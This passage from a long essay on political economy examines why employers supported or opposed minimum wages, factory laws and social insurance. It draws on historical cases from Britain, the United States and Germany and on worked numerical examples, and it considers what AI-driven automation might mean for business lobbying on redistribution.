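Saint-Paul's model has no foreign trade. A carmaker that can export could sell to a middle class abroad, which weakens its motive to lobby its own government. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that if one country taxed capital to fund a basic income without coordinating with others, owners would have an incentive to move their capital abroad. In Saint-Paul's model, that would lower the ceiling on the tax rate, and a low ceiling leads a decisive middle-class producer to favour a ban.

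Public borrowing would ease the conflict for a while. In the model, the government pays out only what it collects in profit tax, so every gain for the carmaker costs the miller something. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* shows that a basic income tied to total income, without a new tax to fund it, works like a cut in the effective tax rates on capital, labour and AI. Both kinds of producer could accept that. The conflict would return when the government raised taxes or cut spending to cover the debt.

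### What happens as wages approach zero

The most important assumption here is that everyone keeps an ordinary wage. In the model, AI replaces only skilled staff. People without skilled jobs keep working, and in the untaxed example half of them make things for the owners by the old method. The rest of this section extends Saint-Paul's formulas to a case he does not consider, in which the ordinary wage, l, also shrinks while prices and costs stay as before.

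When the wage is 1, a food producer at rank 0.8 sells to everybody and wants no tax. But its preferred tax rate is now 2 − 2.5l, which rises quickly as l falls.

| Remaining wage | Goods people can afford without a tax | Tax wanted by the producer at rank 0.8 | Furthest rank that any profit tax can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 | None | 2 |
| 0.6 | Up to 0.6 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Up to 0.5 | 75% | 1 |
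| 0.4 | Up to 0.4 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | Up to 0.1 | No rate is high enough | 0.2 |

As wages fall, food producers end up in the position carmakers were in earlier, and for a time they strongly want redistribution. After that, a profit tax cannot keep them in business. The profits come from household spending, so profits shrink along with wages, and the tax can return only part of that spending. If wages fall to zero, so do sales, profits and the basic income that the tax funds.

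Competitive lobbying still leads to no tax at every wage above that, because producers as a group get back only 50 cents per dollar they pay in. A few makers of the most basic goods would outbid everyone else even as the market around them disappeared.

The outcome changes if the money comes from outside this circle. Suppose the wage is 0.4 and the government pays each person another 0.4, raised from, say, AI companies' business abroad. People can then buy goods up to rank 0.8, and total profit doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Producers up to rank 0.4 neither gain nor lose, so they have no reason to oppose the payment. Once wages no longer covered the food bill, grocers would have a strong motive to campaign for redistribution, provided somebody else paid for it.

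## Why have some employers asked for higher minimum standards?

A company that wants households to have more money usually wants someone else to pay for it, and a higher minimum standard can make its competitors pay. A minimum wage costs nothing to a firm whose staff already earn more, but it raises the costs of rivals that pay less, which economists call raising rivals' costs. One firm may support a higher minimum wage for this reason, while another supports it because it wants customers with more money to spend.

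Suppose two firms make the same product and sell it for $10. The automated firm uses 0.2 hours of labour per item and pays $15 an hour. The labour-intensive firm uses 0.6 hours and pays $10. Both spend $9 per item in total, and each sells a million items a year. The government then sets a minimum wage of $12. Suppose the price rises to $11, the automated firm keeps all its sales and the labour-intensive firm loses a fifth of its sales.

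| | Automated firm | Labour-intensive firm |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per item | $3 | $6 |
| Other costs per item | $6 | $3 |
| Yearly profit before the law | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost per item with a $12 floor | $9 | $10.20 |
| Yearly profit with a $12 floor | $2 million | $640,000 |

The automated firm doubles its profit without giving anyone a raise. It could even accept a minimum wage higher than what it pays now. A $16 minimum would add 20 cents to its cost per item and $3.60 to its rival's, so it would still gain if the price rose by more than 20 cents and it kept its customers.

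The workers may gain nothing as a group. The labour-intensive firm's staff earn 20% more per hour, but the firm needs 20% fewer hours, so its payroll falls from $6 million to $5.76 million. The law would benefit the automated firm without giving a grocer the richer shoppers it wanted. Employers' support for a minimum standard is therefore weak evidence that they want redistribution.

### Britain's Factory Acts

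The best-known historical claim of this kind concerns British textile mills. In 1833 Parliament banned most of them from employing children under nine, limited children aged nine to twelve to eight hours a day and those aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours, and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), the economist Marvel argued that large manufacturers wanted the law because it would hurt smaller ones. Historians had usually credited the law to humanitarian campaigners and workers' organisations.

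Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises Marvel's case. Large mills mostly ran on steam, while smaller mills ran on river water and relied more on children. When drought or floods stopped the water mills, their owners wanted children to work long hours afterwards to catch up. A limit on children's hours would therefore raise the water mills' costs, cut their output and push up the price of cloth. The electoral reform of 1832 had just brought more manufacturers into Parliament. Marvel also found that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately, but he was not sure whether this was because large mills had political influence or because small mills committed more offences.

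Water-powered mills employed proportionally more children than steam-powered mills, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) reports that the proportion was 50% to 200% higher in water mills in 1835, before inspectors began to enforce the Act. The low-end estimate is that children made up 14% of workers in steam mills and 21% in water mills. The Act cut the youngest workers' legal day in cotton mills from twelve hours to eight, so a steam mill with 100 workers had to replace the hours of about five children, and a water mill those of about seven. Because children were the cheapest workers, this would have put water mills at only a small disadvantage. At the high end, using Manchester's figures of 11% for steam mills and 33% for water mills, a steam mill would have had to replace the hours of about four children and a water mill those of eleven,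 which would have given steam-mill owners a much stronger reason to lobby.

The politics fit Marvel's argument less well. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, studied the owners' testimony and private accounts. Parliament had been considering a ten-hour day for young workers, which would in practice have shortened the adult day too. Owners of both steam and water mills opposed it. Holland Hoole gave evidence based on a steam-powered mill in Manchester, and Robert Hyde Greg on a water-powered mill in rural Cheshire that depended on child apprentices. Greg's figures strongly influenced the official inquiry, which rejected the ten-hour day and proposed the milder law that passed. A commissioner had Greg's private accounts for that mill, but Greg did not show him the better results from the family's other mills.

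The mill owner with the most influence on the 1833 Act ran the type of mill that Marvel thinks the Act was meant to harm. Steam-mill owners may still have welcomed the Act, perhaps for strategic reasons, but their testimony mainly shows that they preferred it to a ten-hour day.

Some mill owners campaigned for a stricter standard. John Fielden, whose family ran mills at Todmorden, argued for a ten-hour law. His own mills had long worked ten-hour days, so the law would have cost him little and would have stopped competitors from undercutting him by working longer. Toms and Shepherd conclude that he and William Kenworthy, of a steam-powered firm in Blackburn, wanted all mills to compete under the same rules.

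But Fielden and Kenworthy also worried about unrest, because power looms were throwing handloom weavers out of work in their towns. There had been riots and machine-breaking in 1826, and Kenworthy, who had invented an automatic feature for looms, wrote that inventors' lives had often been in danger. Both men hoped that shorter hours would spread the work and calm their districts. Greg did not need a law to do this, because labour was scarce in his district and the workforce was quiet.

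Parliament passed the ten-hour day law in 1847. Mill owners had feared it, perhaps because it threatened their profits. Going by the accounts of one opponent's mill, cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced profit by a quarter if nothing else changed. But the law applied to every mill, so prices could adjust. Toms and Shepherd report that the average return on capital in samples of cotton firms was 6.6% in 1836–1847 and 11.8% in 1849–1860. The trade cycle could explain much of the rise, but it is hard to argue from these figures that the law ruined mill owners.

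Other scholars give different reasons for the Factory Acts. Özgür (2012) reviews two of them in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*. The economist Nassau Senior thought adult spinners wanted to raise the price of their own labour, and the historian Karl Polanyi thought landowners were resisting the power of mill owners. Özgür also examined four books from the twelve years after the Act. Two blamed pressure from workers and two emphasised bad conditions.

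Mill owners may also have shared an interest in the Acts, because each gained from working people to exhaustion but all needed a healthy workforce later. Ertürk (2019), in *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, argues that the Acts helped solve this problem, and that organised workers made the rules credible by punishing employers who cheated. Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, also treats the Acts as a way to stop firms and households from overusing labour. This motive resembles the layoff trap more closely than Marvel's does, because every firm gains from a rule that none would follow alone. But manufacturers mostly resisted the early Acts, and some, as local magistrates, judged cases against mills, so few seem to have recognised this interest at the time.

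The law did not end child labour in the mills, whatever the owners intended. *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) reports that textile factories still employed nearly 60,000 children under thirteen in 1851.

### The American wage floor of 1938

The same argument took place on a larger scale in the United States, between regions rather than between users of steam and water power. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, scheduled to rise to 40 cents by 1945. It also required overtime pay after 44 hours a week, a threshold that would later fall to 40. Northern factories paid well above 25 cents, while many Southern ones did not.

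*Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (Wu 2025) reports that in 1937 the South employed 16% of American manufacturing workers but paid 10% of the country's manufacturing wages, so its average factory pay was a little under 60% of pay elsewhere. It also cites a 1939 survey, which found that 23% of factory workers covered by the law in the Southeast earned less than 30 cents an hour, compared with 3% in the Northeast.

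Southern politicians said that Northern industry wanted to remove their region's main advantage. Samuel McReynolds, a Tennessee congressman, called the Fair Labor Standards bill "a tariff against southern goods". According to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, an Indiana congressman who supported the bill asked how his state's canneries could survive against Georgia canneries that paid women $4.50 for a week of ten-hour days. Robert Jackson, a senior Justice Department official, also told Congress that the law would protect fair employers from rivals that ran sweatshops.

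Northern manufacturers had more to gain from higher Southern wages if they had Southern competitors. By Wu's figures, Southern mills employed 77% of cotton-goods workers in 1937, so a Massachusetts cotton mill had a strong motive to raise Southern wages. The South made no cars or steel-mill products in those statistics, so Detroit's carmakers could gain nothing from higher wages there.

Cotton manufacturers had already accepted higher labour standards when the rules bound their whole industry. A 1933 recovery law suspended antitrust rules, and industries wrote their own codes of competition. The cotton code, one of the first, abolished child labour, limited the week to 40 hours and set a minimum wage of $13 a week in the North and $12 in the South. After the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, many employers went back to cheaper labour. Grossman reports that about 40% of government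 contractors cut pay below the old standards or lengthened hours beyond them. Employers that had been willing to pay more had less reason to do so once their competitors no longer had to.

The business community was still largely against the 1938 Act, according to Samuel's *Troubled passage* (2000). Samuel adds that the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Federation of Labor both fought a proposed federal wage board, which the Federation feared would interfere with union bargaining. Grossman mentions that some firms pressed to get the bill out of a hostile House committee but does not name them. Members of Congress proposed 72 amendments, almost all of which would have weakened the bill.

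Exemptions also show what employers wanted. The Act left out farming, local shops, restaurants and domestic service, and covered only about a fifth of the labour force. A local shop could therefore benefit, because its customers might earn more at the factory while the wages it paid stayed the same. Farmers could hope for the same, but Harold Knutson, a Minnesota congressman, warned that they would pay more for goods and lose workers to better-paid factory jobs. Grossman's history does not mention shopkeepers campaigning for the law.

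Regional rivalry probably did not decide the outcome. Seltzer (1995), in *The Political Economy of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, modelled the votes using regional wage differences, the strength of groups that supported a minimum wage and legislators' ideology, and found that the North–South division had little influence. Objections from interest groups had more effect on the content, as when the House replaced the wage board with a flat rate.

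Southern Democrats were nevertheless prominent opponents. Fleck (2002), in *Democratic Opposition to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, argues that this was partly because low-wage Southern workers, who stood to gain from the wage floor, were excluded from voting and so could not punish a congressman for opposing it. Seltzer disputed how much Southern institutions mattered, and Fleck replied in 2004 that Seltzer's assumptions were indefensible. If Fleck is right, Southern "no" votes reflected who could vote as well as what mill owners wanted. Neither account relies on a Northern business campaign to explain why the Act passed.

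The law seems to have hurt low-wage producers, as theory predicts. Wu compares industries and states before and after it took effect and finds that factory employment fell more where more workers had earned less than the new minimum. Average pay rose in many poor Southern counties, but only because employment fell faster than the total wage bill. His estimates do not show how many jobs were lost. They compare 1937 with 1939, and the severe recession between those years may have hit low-wage factories especially hard. Enforcement was also limited, with 109 inspectors for some 250,000 workplaces in the first year.

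### Walmart, Amazon and McDonald's

Congress extended the federal minimum wage to large retailers in 1961, so they could no longer benefit from their customers' raises without paying the higher minimum themselves. Some have since asked for a higher minimum anyway.

In October 2005 Lee Scott, Walmart's chief executive, urged Congress to look at raising the minimum wage, then $5.15 an hour, saying that Walmart's customers did not have enough money for basic necessities between pay cheques. This is the clearest case of a large retailer giving its customers' poverty as the reason for a wage law. But Scott named no figure or bill, and he said Walmart's average pay was nearly twice the minimum. Smaller shops that paid close to $5.15 would have borne more of the cost.

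In October 2018, after months of public criticism and in a tight labour market, Amazon raised its own minimum pay in the United States to $15 an hour and said it would lobby for a higher federal minimum, which was $7.25. In 2021 it endorsed the Raise the Wage Act, a bill to raise the federal minimum to $15 by 2025, and bought newspaper advertisements to support it.

McDonald's went only as far as telling the National Restaurant Association, in March 2019, that it would no longer take part in lobbying against minimum-wage increases. It did not promise to lobby for them, and the association continued to lobby against them. Franchisees run about 95% of McDonald's American restaurants and pay the staff, while the company earns mostly rent and royalties tied to the restaurants' sales. A higher wage that raised menu prices would hurt the franchisees' profits more than the company's income.

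Their positions changed with the details of each law.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., 2013: $12.50 an hour | Only the largest retailers | Walmart threatened to cancel three planned stores, and the mayor vetoed the bill |
| Federal, 2021: $15 an hour | Nearly all employers | Amazon, already paying $15, endorsed it; Walmart, whose starting pay was $11, wanted a slower rise that varied by region |
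| California, 2022–2023: a council able to set up to $22 an hour | Only large fast-food chains | McDonald's campaigned against it, and the industry then accepted $20 in a deal that removed other threats |

Walmart and McDonald's opposed laws that applied to them but exempted smaller rivals. This fits the theory that large employers support higher standards to raise their rivals' costs, but it also fits a simple wish to avoid higher costs. Even a firm that wanted its customers to have more money would have objected, because one chain's staff buy only a tiny share of what it sells, as was true of Ford's workers.

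The 2021 federal bill is a better test because it would have raised incomes across the country. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that affected workers would gain $333 billion in pay over ten years, or about $33 billion a year, after subtracting the wages of people who lost their jobs. If workers spent 90% of that and a tenth of the spending went to Walmart, the company would gain about $3 billion in sales and, at a 10% margin, $300 million in profit. If half of its roughly 1.5 million American employees each received $2 more an hour for 1,500 hours a year, its pay bill would rise by $2.25 billion. Walmart might recover part of that by raising prices, but shoppers would then have less to spend.

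Customers' incomes could therefore have been a real but small consideration for Walmart. Its own pay bill mattered much more, which fits its position. Amazon had already raised its pay, so the new law would have added little to its costs but a lot to those of shops that paid $9 or $10. Amazon may have supported the bill to raise its rivals' costs, but it also had a reputation to repair, and that alone could have been the reason.

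The companies that wanted a higher minimum wage acted largely on their own, while most of the retail industry opposed it. The National Retail Federation, which represents chains and small shops, opposed both the $15 minimum wage bill that the House passed in 2019 and the 2021 version.

### What an AI company might gain from a wage floor

AI could make the gap between the two firms in the opening example much wider. An online retailer with robots in its warehouses and AI agents answering its customers might need a tenth as much labour per order as a department store. A higher minimum wage would barely raise the retailer's costs, so it could support the increase in public, earn goodwill from workers and take sales from the store.

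The floor would also encourage the store to automate. Wu cites a 1997 study by Seltzer that found the 1938 minimum wage led Southern hosiery mills to mechanise and cut jobs. The seven-firm layoff model, in which each firm automated 65% of its tasks, gives a rough idea of how this could work with AI. If a law raised the wage by a tenth and the cost of AI stayed the same, each firm would automate 74.5%. Workers' total income, including the pay and benefits that replace some of what they lose, would fall from 54.5% of the original wage bill to 52.6%. People who kept their jobs would be better off, but households as a whole would spend less.

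Like the maker of self-checkout machines, a company that sells AI would gain sales from a higher minimum wage, and it would also look generous. Retailers that depend on low-wage shoppers would have to consider whether the raises outweighed the layoffs. In 2005 cashiers were hard to replace, so Scott could reasonably expect a higher minimum wage to leave shoppers with more money. That outcome becomes much less likely as AI gets cheaper.

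The motive would fade as automation spread. Once the department store also had few employees, a wage floor would not raise its costs, so the online retailer would gain nothing from one. Automated firms are therefore most likely to support a wage floor while some companies have replaced their staff and others have not.

Limits on working hours could appeal to the same firms. If AI let an insurer's staff do 40 hours' work in 32, the insurer could adopt a 32-hour week and ask for a law requiring its slower competitors to do the same, much as Fielden did with ten hours. An AI developer might support such a law for Kenworthy's reason, to spread the remaining work before people angry about job losses turned against its machines. Unlike a higher minimum wage, a shorter week could keep more people in work, provided employers did not respond by automating the work done in the lost hours.

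Labour-intensive firms could use the tactic against automated ones by asking for an automation tax. In the two-firm example, the automated firm uses 0.4 fewer hours of labour per item than its rival. A tax of $2 on each hour of labour its machines replace would add 80 cents to its cost per item and nothing to its rival's. Shops, care homes and restaurants that still relied on human workers would have a competitive reason to back the tax, whether or not they cared about their customers' incomes.

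## Did employers help to create social insurance, or only accept it?

Social insurance is harder for employers to support than a minimum wage, because most schemes charge every employer they cover, including those that already pay well. Still, some prominent employers in Germany and the United States backed accident insurance, pensions and unemployment benefits when governments introduced them, and political scientists disagree about why. Some argue that these employers expected the schemes to benefit their firms and helped create them. Others argue that most employers would have preferred no scheme and supported one only when they expected something worse.

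The dispute matters for predicting what companies might do as AI displaces workers. If employers wanted social insurance, companies that would gain from redistribution might start a campaign for it. If employers mostly gave in to pressure, companies are more likely to join late, after voters or unions have made some law probable.

### Accidents at work

An American worker hurt on the job in the early 1900s usually had to sue the employer to get any money, and most firms found these lawsuits costly and unpredictable. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) describes how business groups came to favour workers' compensation, which pays injured workers automatically. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers. Hacker and Pierson quote the historian James Weinstein, who wrote that 95% of these employers supported automatic compensation,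 although he probably meant 95% of those who replied. States began to pass compensation laws that year, and the laws spread rapidly.

Employers had reason to support workers' compensation even without the threat of a harsher law, because accidents were already costing them money. Most American firms can dismiss staff without severance pay, so a public benefit for displaced workers would not save them much, though it could save firms in parts of Europe a lot. *Bringing Power Back In* (Paster, 2015), a review of research on business and the welfare state, reports that employers sometimes welcomed public early-retirement schemes where unions and job-protection rules made it hard to cut staff. Large firms used the schemes most. In Germany, employers' associations later turned against the schemes as labour costs rose, apparently because small firms had gained influence. A large German bank that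 replaced clerks with AI might likewise want a public scheme to pay older clerks to leave, while the small firms that shared the cost might object.

German employers also liked accident insurance, which became compulsory in 1884, because they controlled it. Their associations ran the scheme without unions or the state (Mares 2003, *The Sources of Business Interest in Social Insurance*). Employers held only half the seats on the bodies that ran old-age insurance and a third of those on the supervisory councils of sickness insurance.

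Mares argues that a firm has to give up control over benefits to share risk more widely. A company's own benefit plan gives it full control but covers only its own workers, while a universal state scheme spreads the risk across the whole population but gives the company no say. Large firms with skilled workers should care most about control, because they can use benefits to reward and keep those workers. Small firms with unskilled workers should care more about the cost.

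How much a firm wants to share risk depends on how dangerous its work is. Suppose a mine and a textile mill each employ 1,000 people, and each serious injury costs 500 marks in benefits. The mine has 20 such injuries a year and the mill has 4. If each pays for its own injuries, the mine pays 10,000 marks and the mill pays 2,000. If both pay the same rate into a common fund, each pays 6,000. The mine would therefore want the common fund, and the mill would want contributions based on each industry's injury record.

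The same reasoning applies to unemployment caused by AI. A call-centre company that expects to lay off half its staff would gain from a fund that charged all employers the same rate. A chain of care homes that expects no layoffs would be paying for the call centre's, so it would want each employer's contributions to rise with the number of people it laid off.

The historical evidence for Mares's theory is hard to interpret because, as Paster points out, the associations Mares studied that represented large firms also represented firms with skilled workers and high risks. Her cases therefore cannot show which of these features led the associations to support social insurance.

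### Pensions that protected a tariff

American industry also accepted the Civil War pensions, which the federal government paid to Union veterans and their survivors, because of the tax that funded them. At its peak, the programme supported a million people and took up 37% of federal spending.

Much of the money for pensions came from tariffs, which protected northern manufacturers from foreign competition. The tariffs raised more than the government needed, and the surplus strengthened demands in Congress to cut them. Pension spending rose sharply at about the same time. It used up the surplus, so manufacturers could keep their protection, and it won votes for their main ally, the Republican Party. Tariffs' share of revenue later fell, from 37% in 1902 to 7% in 1922. Hacker and Pierson argue that business then had no reason to support federal social programmes.

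Their evidence that business wanted the pensions is circumstantial. It is mainly the timing and the lack of protest from business groups, which fought much smaller programmes. But the mechanism is plausible and could recur. For example, a domestic robot maker that wanted a tariff on foreign robots might support using the revenue for cheques to households, because voters who received the cheques would defend the tariff.

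### Who wanted the Social Security Act?

Scholars have argued most about the Social Security Act of 1935, which laid the foundation of the American welfare state. It created a federal old-age pension, funded by a 2% payroll tax that employers and workers split equally. It also led the states to set up unemployment insurance and gave them money to support poor elderly people and dependent children.

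Until then, the states had made most American social policy, and they had done little because they feared that firms would move away or lose business to rivals elsewhere. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws, all of them optional for counties, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension under them. No state had unemployment, health or old-age insurance. The states spent more freely on highways, which helped business. Between 1902 and 1927, state and local highway spending grew tenfold to $1.8 billion, while public welfare spending grew fourfold to $157 million.

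Hacker and Pierson argue that the Depression weakened business politically in several ways. Private investment had already collapsed, so threatening to withhold it had less effect. Policymaking moved to Washington, and a firm could not escape a federal law by moving to another state. The Republicans, the main allies of business, lost heavily in Congress, and the Townsend movement mobilised voters to demand generous old-age pensions.

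The political scientist Peter Swenson gives employers a larger role in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002). He accepts that voters and social movements created the pressure for reform and that much of the business community opposed the Act. But he argues that executives at leading companies had signalled what kind of law they would accept, and that reformers designed the Act to win such companies' support after it passed.

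Some large companies had a reason to come round to the Act because they already paid pensions and their competitors did not. Suppose one company spends 4% of its payroll on pensions and its rival spends nothing. Under the Act, both pay the new 1% employer's tax. If the first company then cuts its own plan by 2% of payroll, because the government now pays part of each pension, its combined cost of pensions and tax falls to 3% while its rival's rises to 1%. Its disadvantage shrinks from 4% of payroll to 2%.

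Swenson compares the American case with Sweden, where employers also wanted rules that would bind other employers. In the 1930s, Swedish building firms, which faced no foreign competition, paid higher wages than metalworking firms that exported. Employers and unions in metalworking both pushed for centralised wage bargaining, partly to narrow this gap. In his account, Swedish exporters wanted to restrain firms that paid more than they did, whereas American companies with pension plans gained from a burden on firms that offered less. The Swedish example is about wages, but it shows how employers and workers in one industry can ally against another industry.

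Hacker and Pierson reply that few American companies stood to gain from Social Security. Nearly half of the workers with private pension plans were in the railway industry, which was due to get its own federal scheme. The other plans covered no more than about 5% of the civilian workforce, and most promised little because the employer could withhold the pension at will. For most firms, Social Security was a new cost. Edwin Witte, the main architect of the Social Security Act, recalled that his committee paid little attention to existing private plans, so the committee is unlikely to have designed the Act around them.

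Testimony from the time also suggests that supporters were rare. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the employers who advised the government, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like Social Security, and said that President Roosevelt was "lucky to get five" to serve on the advisory council. Swenson cites an informal survey of 24 industries that a publishers' representative presented to the Senate, but its author reported that industry approved of the Act's aims, feared its payroll tax and wanted "very slow action".

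Employers who took part in drafting the Act had little success in changing it. The five on the advisory council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance and preferred a version that could have given the federal government more control. They lost on both points. More than 100 companies, including Gulf Oil and Borden, reportedly backed an amendment to exempt firms that had their own pension plans. The Senate passed it, but dropped it after Roosevelt and the House objected. Hacker and Pierson think these companies backed the amendment to keep control of their pensions. Their support fits Swenson's theory just as well, because an exempt company would have kept its plan while rivals without one paid the new tax.

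The employers with the most influence were in the South, where landowners and manufacturers relied on cheap labour. Southern Democrats held powerful positions in Congress, and almost all the changes Congress made reduced federal authority. Congress also excluded farm and domestic workers from the insurance schemes, partly for administrative reasons. This exclusion left out three-fifths of Black workers. So in the strongest case of business influence over the Act, employers limited redistribution.

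### Real and strategic preferences

If a few employers got part of what they wanted, it is tempting to conclude that they were powerful. Hacker and Pierson explain the mistake with an abstract example. Suppose A and B disagree about a policy, and the options form a line from A's favourite to B's favourite:

A0, A1, A2, B2, B1, B0

If Congress considers only B1 and B2 and chooses B2, A has won the vote, because B2 is closer to A's end of the line. But B has had far more influence, because something kept A0, A1 and A2 off the agenda.

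Employers in 1935 were in A's position. Most of them did not want the law, but they had to choose between versions of it, and some supported the version they disliked least. Their real preference was for no law, or at most a very limited one, so this support reflected a strategic preference for the best outcome they still thought possible.

In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, privately told a group of prominent employers that nearly all the members of a business council advising the government opposed unemployment insurance. He complained that instead of saying so, they were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". Witte warned that violent opposition from employers could cause trouble later, which supports Swenson's view that reformers cared about business. But Witte said in the same statement that unemployment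 insurance could probably pass Congress "whether a single employer is for it or not".

Evidence from after a law passes can be misleading too. In an impressionistic survey that *Fortune* magazine published in 1939, only 17% of business executives wanted to repeal Social Security. If no earlier evidence had survived, a historian might have concluded that business had supported it from the start. Hacker and Pierson warn against inferring earlier attitudes from later ones, because opponents may simply have given up, won changes to the law or adapted their companies to it. Firms harmed by the law may also have closed, leaving a larger share of supporters among those that remained.

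### Swenson's reply

Swenson believes that his critics have made it too easy to dismiss evidence of business support. A historian who assumes that employers oppose social insurance can treat anything employers say in its favour as a tactic, so no statement could disprove the assumption.

Swenson (2005), in *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, discusses Henry Axel Bueck, the chief executive of Germany's most powerful industrial association. Bueck supported the accident, health and pension laws of the 1880s and continued to support them for the next two decades. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped the laws would turn workers away from socialism, but Bueck correctly predicted that they would not. If he did not expect them to calm the workers, fear of unrest is a poor explanation for his support. But he may have feared a less favourable law, and his warmest praise for the laws came about twenty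 years later.

Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme created in 1965 for older Americans, is a stronger example. Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, argues that many large corporations supported it genuinely rather than strategically, even though national business organisations opposed it. Companies that had promised health cover to their retired workers could save money if the government took over part of the cost, and a 1964 memorandum in the United Auto Workers' files estimated what the three big carmakers might save. Swenson also points out that Congress was not considering a more radical plan that might have frightened companies into supporting Medicare.

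Many consumer-facing industries opposed Medicare. Restaurant, hotel and retail associations testified or wrote to Congress against it, according to Swenson's notes. Their members might have gained some sales if older people had spent less on hospital bills, but they employed many people, and a payroll tax helped to pay for Medicare. Restaurants also objected to a plan to count waiters' tips when calculating the tax. The associations may not have represented all their members, which is why Swenson criticizes relying on official positions. Their opposition still fits the earlier example of the supermarket chain, which lost money when a payroll tax paid for the transfer to its customers.

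### Protagonists, consenters and antagonists

Much of the dispute concerns employers who neither fought for a law nor opposed it to the end. In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) calls these employers consenters. Protagonists want a reform for its own sake and push for it, while antagonists oppose it. Korpi expects employers to be antagonists or consenters, and parties that represent workers to be protagonists. People with low incomes face greater risks of unemployment, illness and poverty and have less money to protect themselves, so they have the most to gain from political action. Employers have more power in markets, where money matters most, and prefer low taxes.

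Korpi directs this argument mainly at scholars who think some employers need social insurance because they need skilled workers. On their theory, people hesitate to learn a skill that is useful in only one industry, because they could lose its value along with their job. Employers who rely on such skills should therefore want generous unemployment benefits, which reduce that risk. He argues that these scholars have mistaken consent for real support, because they relied on positions that employers took late in the process or after a law had passed.

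German evidence mostly supports him. Employers there backed unemployment insurance in the 1920s, but Paster found that they did so because a majority in parliament already favoured it and they hoped to influence the details. He also cites research by Brosig showing that German employers' federations have consistently pressed for rules that make unemployed people accept work outside their trade. A federation that wanted benefits to protect specialised skills would have pressed for unemployed people to be allowed to refuse such work. AI would further weaken employers' motive to protect these skills, since a company that expects machines to take over skilled work has little reason to encourage people to learn it.

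Paster concludes that strategic support explains a large share of the cases in which business groups accepted or endorsed new social programmes. Evidence of genuine support is more limited, and much of it comes from unusual circumstances. During the Depression, for example, some American companies with expensive welfare programmes wanted the state to take over part of the burden, but they were a small minority. In his book on Germany, *The Role of Business in the Development of the Welfare State* (2012), Paster argues that employers supported social policy to prevent outcomes that would have been worse for them, including labour unrest and more radical reforms.

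According to Paster, German employers resisted accident insurance, health insurance and pensions less than unemployment benefits, because people who were injured, ill or old could not work anyway. They feared that unemployment benefits would make workers less willing to take jobs and accept discipline. This objection would weaken if AI left many people with no prospect of a job, because paying them would not deprive companies of workers they needed. But as long as companies still had vacancies, they would probably favour benefits for people they did not want to hire over a basic income for everyone.

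### When companies would change sides

A company's strategic support for a law depends on how likely it thinks a costlier law is. Suppose a mild law would cost a company $10 million and a severe one $40 million. If the company backs the mild law, that law passes. If it resists both, either the severe law passes or neither does. The company should back the mild law if it thinks the severe one would otherwise have more than a 25% chance of passing (10 / 40), although it would rather have neither.

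Companies with the most to lose from the severe law should therefore be the first to back the mild one. If the mild law were a small increase in unemployment benefits that cost an AI developer $10 million, and the severe law were a heavy token tax that cost it $1 billion, the developer would have reason to back the mild law if the chance of the token tax was above 1%. A grocer that expected the token tax to pay for cheques to its customers would have no such reason, and might prefer the severe law. An AI company could therefore endorse modest redistribution earlier than a grocer does, without wanting redistribution more.

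Support of this kind can disappear when the threat does, and it can be hard to recognise. After the Second World War, the US Chamber of Commerce proposed extending Social Security to all elderly people, including those who had never paid the tax. The Chamber aimed to contain the programme by eliminating its reserve fund and limiting what it promised, although the plan sounded generous. Hacker and Pierson see the proposal as evidence that the Chamber's earlier restraint had been partly strategic, because it tried to change the programme as soon as the politics looked more favourable. The Eisenhower administration was not interested, and the plan failed.

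Opponents of a law also sometimes become its defenders once it is in place. Hacker and Pierson describe the American examples below, Mares describes the German craft firms, and Paster the other German cases.

| Policy | Employers' position when it was new | Their later position |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance in Wisconsin, 1930s | Most business representatives opposed it | They became enthusiastic when neighbouring states considered more costly plans |
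| US Social Security, 1935 | Most opposed it | By 1950 there was little organised opposition to expanding it |
| Compulsory social insurance, German craft firms, 1880s onwards | Strongly opposed | After 1945 they defended it against plans to reduce employers' role in running it |
| Works councils in Germany | Opposed | Surveys show that executives support them, but business federations still try to limit their rights |
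| Unemployment insurance in Germany, 1920s | Accepted it as the lesser evil | Employers' federations have opposed it since the 1950s |

Social Security gained business support partly because companies had built their own pension plans around it. Many promised workers a certain total pension and paid only the part that Social Security did not cover, so their costs fell when Social Security benefits rose. The first generations of pensioners also received far more than they and their employers had paid in taxes, so Social Security subsidized companies with such plans.

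Something similar could happen with a benefit for people displaced by AI. A company might oppose the benefit when the government proposed it, then cut its severance pay because dismissed staff could claim public money instead. If the government later tried to abolish the benefit, the company would have a reason to lobby to keep it, since losing it would mean paying more severance again or facing angrier staff.

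## Have businesses backed income support to keep people buying?

Businesses have sometimes argued that people need more money to spend, but those that then backed a particular law usually had another reason too. The argument was most popular during the Depression of the 1930s, when American factories stood idle for lack of buyers. Some historians think retailers, housebuilders and their bankers formed a business wing of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief, regulation and labour law, which began in 1933. If they are right, this is the closest precedent for consumer industries campaigning for redistribution.

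### Department stores and the New Deal

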